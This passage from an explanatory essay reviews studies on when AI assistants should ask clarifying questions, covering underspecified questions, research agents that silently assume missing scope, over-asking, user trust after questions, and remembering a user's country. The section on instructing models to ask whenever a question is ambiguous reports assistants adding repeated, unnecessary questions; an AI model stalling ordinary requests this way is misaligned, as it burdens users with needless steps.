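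In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version without its main subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Given the incomplete questions, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases. When they did answer, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

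The instruction in the system prompt to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged clarifying questions. Even so, a third is a low rate of asking when the user's question has such an obvious gap. A question about the emergency number looks complete, so the missing country is harder to detect.

Results for research agents, which search the web and write long reports, fit this explanation. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed the time, place, population or field from research questions. The three agents they tested asked about the missing scope in at most 1.7% of runs on any of three benchmarks. The agents stated an assumption in 3% to 43% of runs, and in the rest they showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

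Reports that stated an assumption generally lost more quality than those that didn't. Stating the assumption may not have caused the loss, since agents may have noticed the missing context mainly in the hardest cases. But the result shows that stating an assumption can't fix a long report written for the wrong country. A user can correct a one-line deadline in seconds, but a wrong report wastes the whole search, so an agent has more reason to ask before starting a report.

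### Why not tell models to ask more?

An instruction to ask whenever a question is ambiguous goes too far. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on GPT-5.4 with simulated users, each with a particular meaning in mind. The table gives averages per conversation for general knowledge questions.

| Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Length in turns | Final accuracy |
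|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.90 | 63% |
| Ask if the question is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.20 | 60% |
| Detailed advice on when and how to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.10 | 65% |

The simple instruction prevented about two thirds of the wrong assumptions but more than doubled the length of conversations, mostly by adding repeated or unnecessary questions. The detailed advice, which the researchers developed from examples of such mistakes, prevented fewer but added very little length. Real users, unlike the simulated ones, might also have given up before the fourth turn.

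Further questions also quickly become less useful. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), an agent that wrote database queries had to ask a set number of questions first. With a limit of two, most of its questions concerned real ambiguities. With a limit of ten, it asked an average of 4.8 useful questions, 2.9 about unimportant details and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer. When a user asks about a tax deadline, one question about the country is likely to be more useful than all the others.

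Models can learn to be more selective about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trained a model that asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, it correctly judged whether a question was needed 84% of the time. It is unknown whether such training carries over to cases where the user's country is missing, since the test covered vague instructions in general.

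Ordinary evaluations give developers little reason to train for this. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) took 3,580 questions from five datasets used to compare models. Three models all classified 1,881 of the questions as needing more context. The paper then supplied the missing context as follow-up questions and answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" for someone who wants to know whether coffee is healthy.

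This context changed which model people preferred. Without it, human judges chose Gemini 1.5 Flash over GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, with ties making up the rest. When both the models and the judges had the context, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. Judges with context also relied less on style and other surface qualities. Without context, judges can therefore favor a fluent answer for the wrong country, because they don't know which country is right.

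The follow-up questions averaged about nine per query, which is too many to ask someone with a simple question about coffee. They are useful for testing models, but an assistant still needs a rule for choosing which, if any, to ask.

### Do users mind being asked?

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people don't seem to mind one or two good questions, but check the assistant's answers less carefully afterwards. The 180 participants used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the requirements that participants had in front of them.

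| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Only about one in six people who had answered the assistant's questions thought this took extra effort. Those who had answered questions accepted more answers, both good and bad, so they had become less critical in general rather than worse at telling them apart. The effect was stronger when a question had touched on the flawed part of the plan. People accepted 60% of these flawed answers, compared with 43% when the flaw concerned something the assistant hadn't asked about. In one scenario, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install a lock themselves, respected the choice and then suggested a lock that would arrive after the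 deadline.

The same could happen when the assistant asks which country the user is in. A user who answers "Portugal" has good reason to think the deadline the assistant then gives is Portuguese, but models sometimes give another country's answer even when the prompt names the right one. A deployer who adds the question should therefore also make the model check the local rule, for instance by supplying the official page.

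The experiment is also an imperfect guide to q, the burden of a question, because the decisions were hypothetical, the participants were paid, and a question about a lock is less personal than one about where someone lives. "Which country's tax rules apply to you?" is better than "Where are you from?", partly because it makes clear why the assistant needs to know. It is also more accurate, since the Mexican student in Madrid would truthfully answer "Mexico" to the second question and might get Mexican tax rules.

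### Remembering the answer

An assistant that remembers the answer needs to ask only once, so the cost of the question is spread over all the later replies that use it:

> ask if q < expected saving per reply × number of later replies that will use the answer

For the recipe, answering for Brazil without asking loses an expected 0.05 points, too little to justify a question that loses 1 point. After 20 such replies, the expected losses add up to the same 1 point. A regular user could reach that number within weeks, so it makes sense to ask about wording early on, but not before every recipe. Remembering the answer also stops small mismatches from accumulating for users from the smaller centre, which a ceiling on the loss from a single reply can't do. Memory doesn't help people who use the assistant once, turn memory off or start each conversation without an account.

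What a model remembers about a user can also go out of date, and the user may never announce the change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier fact obsolete without contradicting it. In one, a user who has said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. *STALE* tested whether models recognised that the old fact no longer held, rejected requests that assumed it was still true and used the new situation in ordinary advice. The best of the models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall.

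Dating each memory helps only partly. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) puts a date on every stored fact in the prompt and, in one condition, includes an instruction to use the most recent value if two conflict. That rule would settle a conflict between "lives in Seattle" and "lives in Portland", but it would not help if the assistant had stored the second fact as "is setting up utilities", with no new address.

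How long a remembered centre stays correct depends on what the assistant uses it for. If the woman in Porto moves to São Paulo, her emergency number changes on arrival and her tax position changes too, perhaps on a different date, but she may keep writing *autocarro* for the rest of her life. If the assistant stores wording and country separately, it can check the country more often than the wording.

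The cost rule also determines when the model should recheck a remembered country. Suppose that 3% of users change country each year. After four months, the chance that the remembered country is wrong reaches 1%, and the expected loss from a wrong tax deadline is 1 point, the same as the loss from asking. *CAPTURE* (2026) adds that the user's answer may be wrong too, so the model should ask only when the chance of an error exceeds the loss from asking divided by the loss from an error, plus the error rate of the answers. If one user in 200 picks the wrong country from the menu, the threshold rises to 1.5%, which takes six months to reach. For recipe spelling, asking again is never worthwhile at these values. For an emergency number, even a month-old memory is too risky to rely on alone, and a remembered home country doesn't show where a travelling user is.

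Between checks that a remembered detail is still correct, the assistant can state that detail in its answers. Writing "For tax residents of Portugal, the deadline is…" adds a few words to the reply and lets a user who has moved to São Paulo see at once that the answer is for the wrong country.
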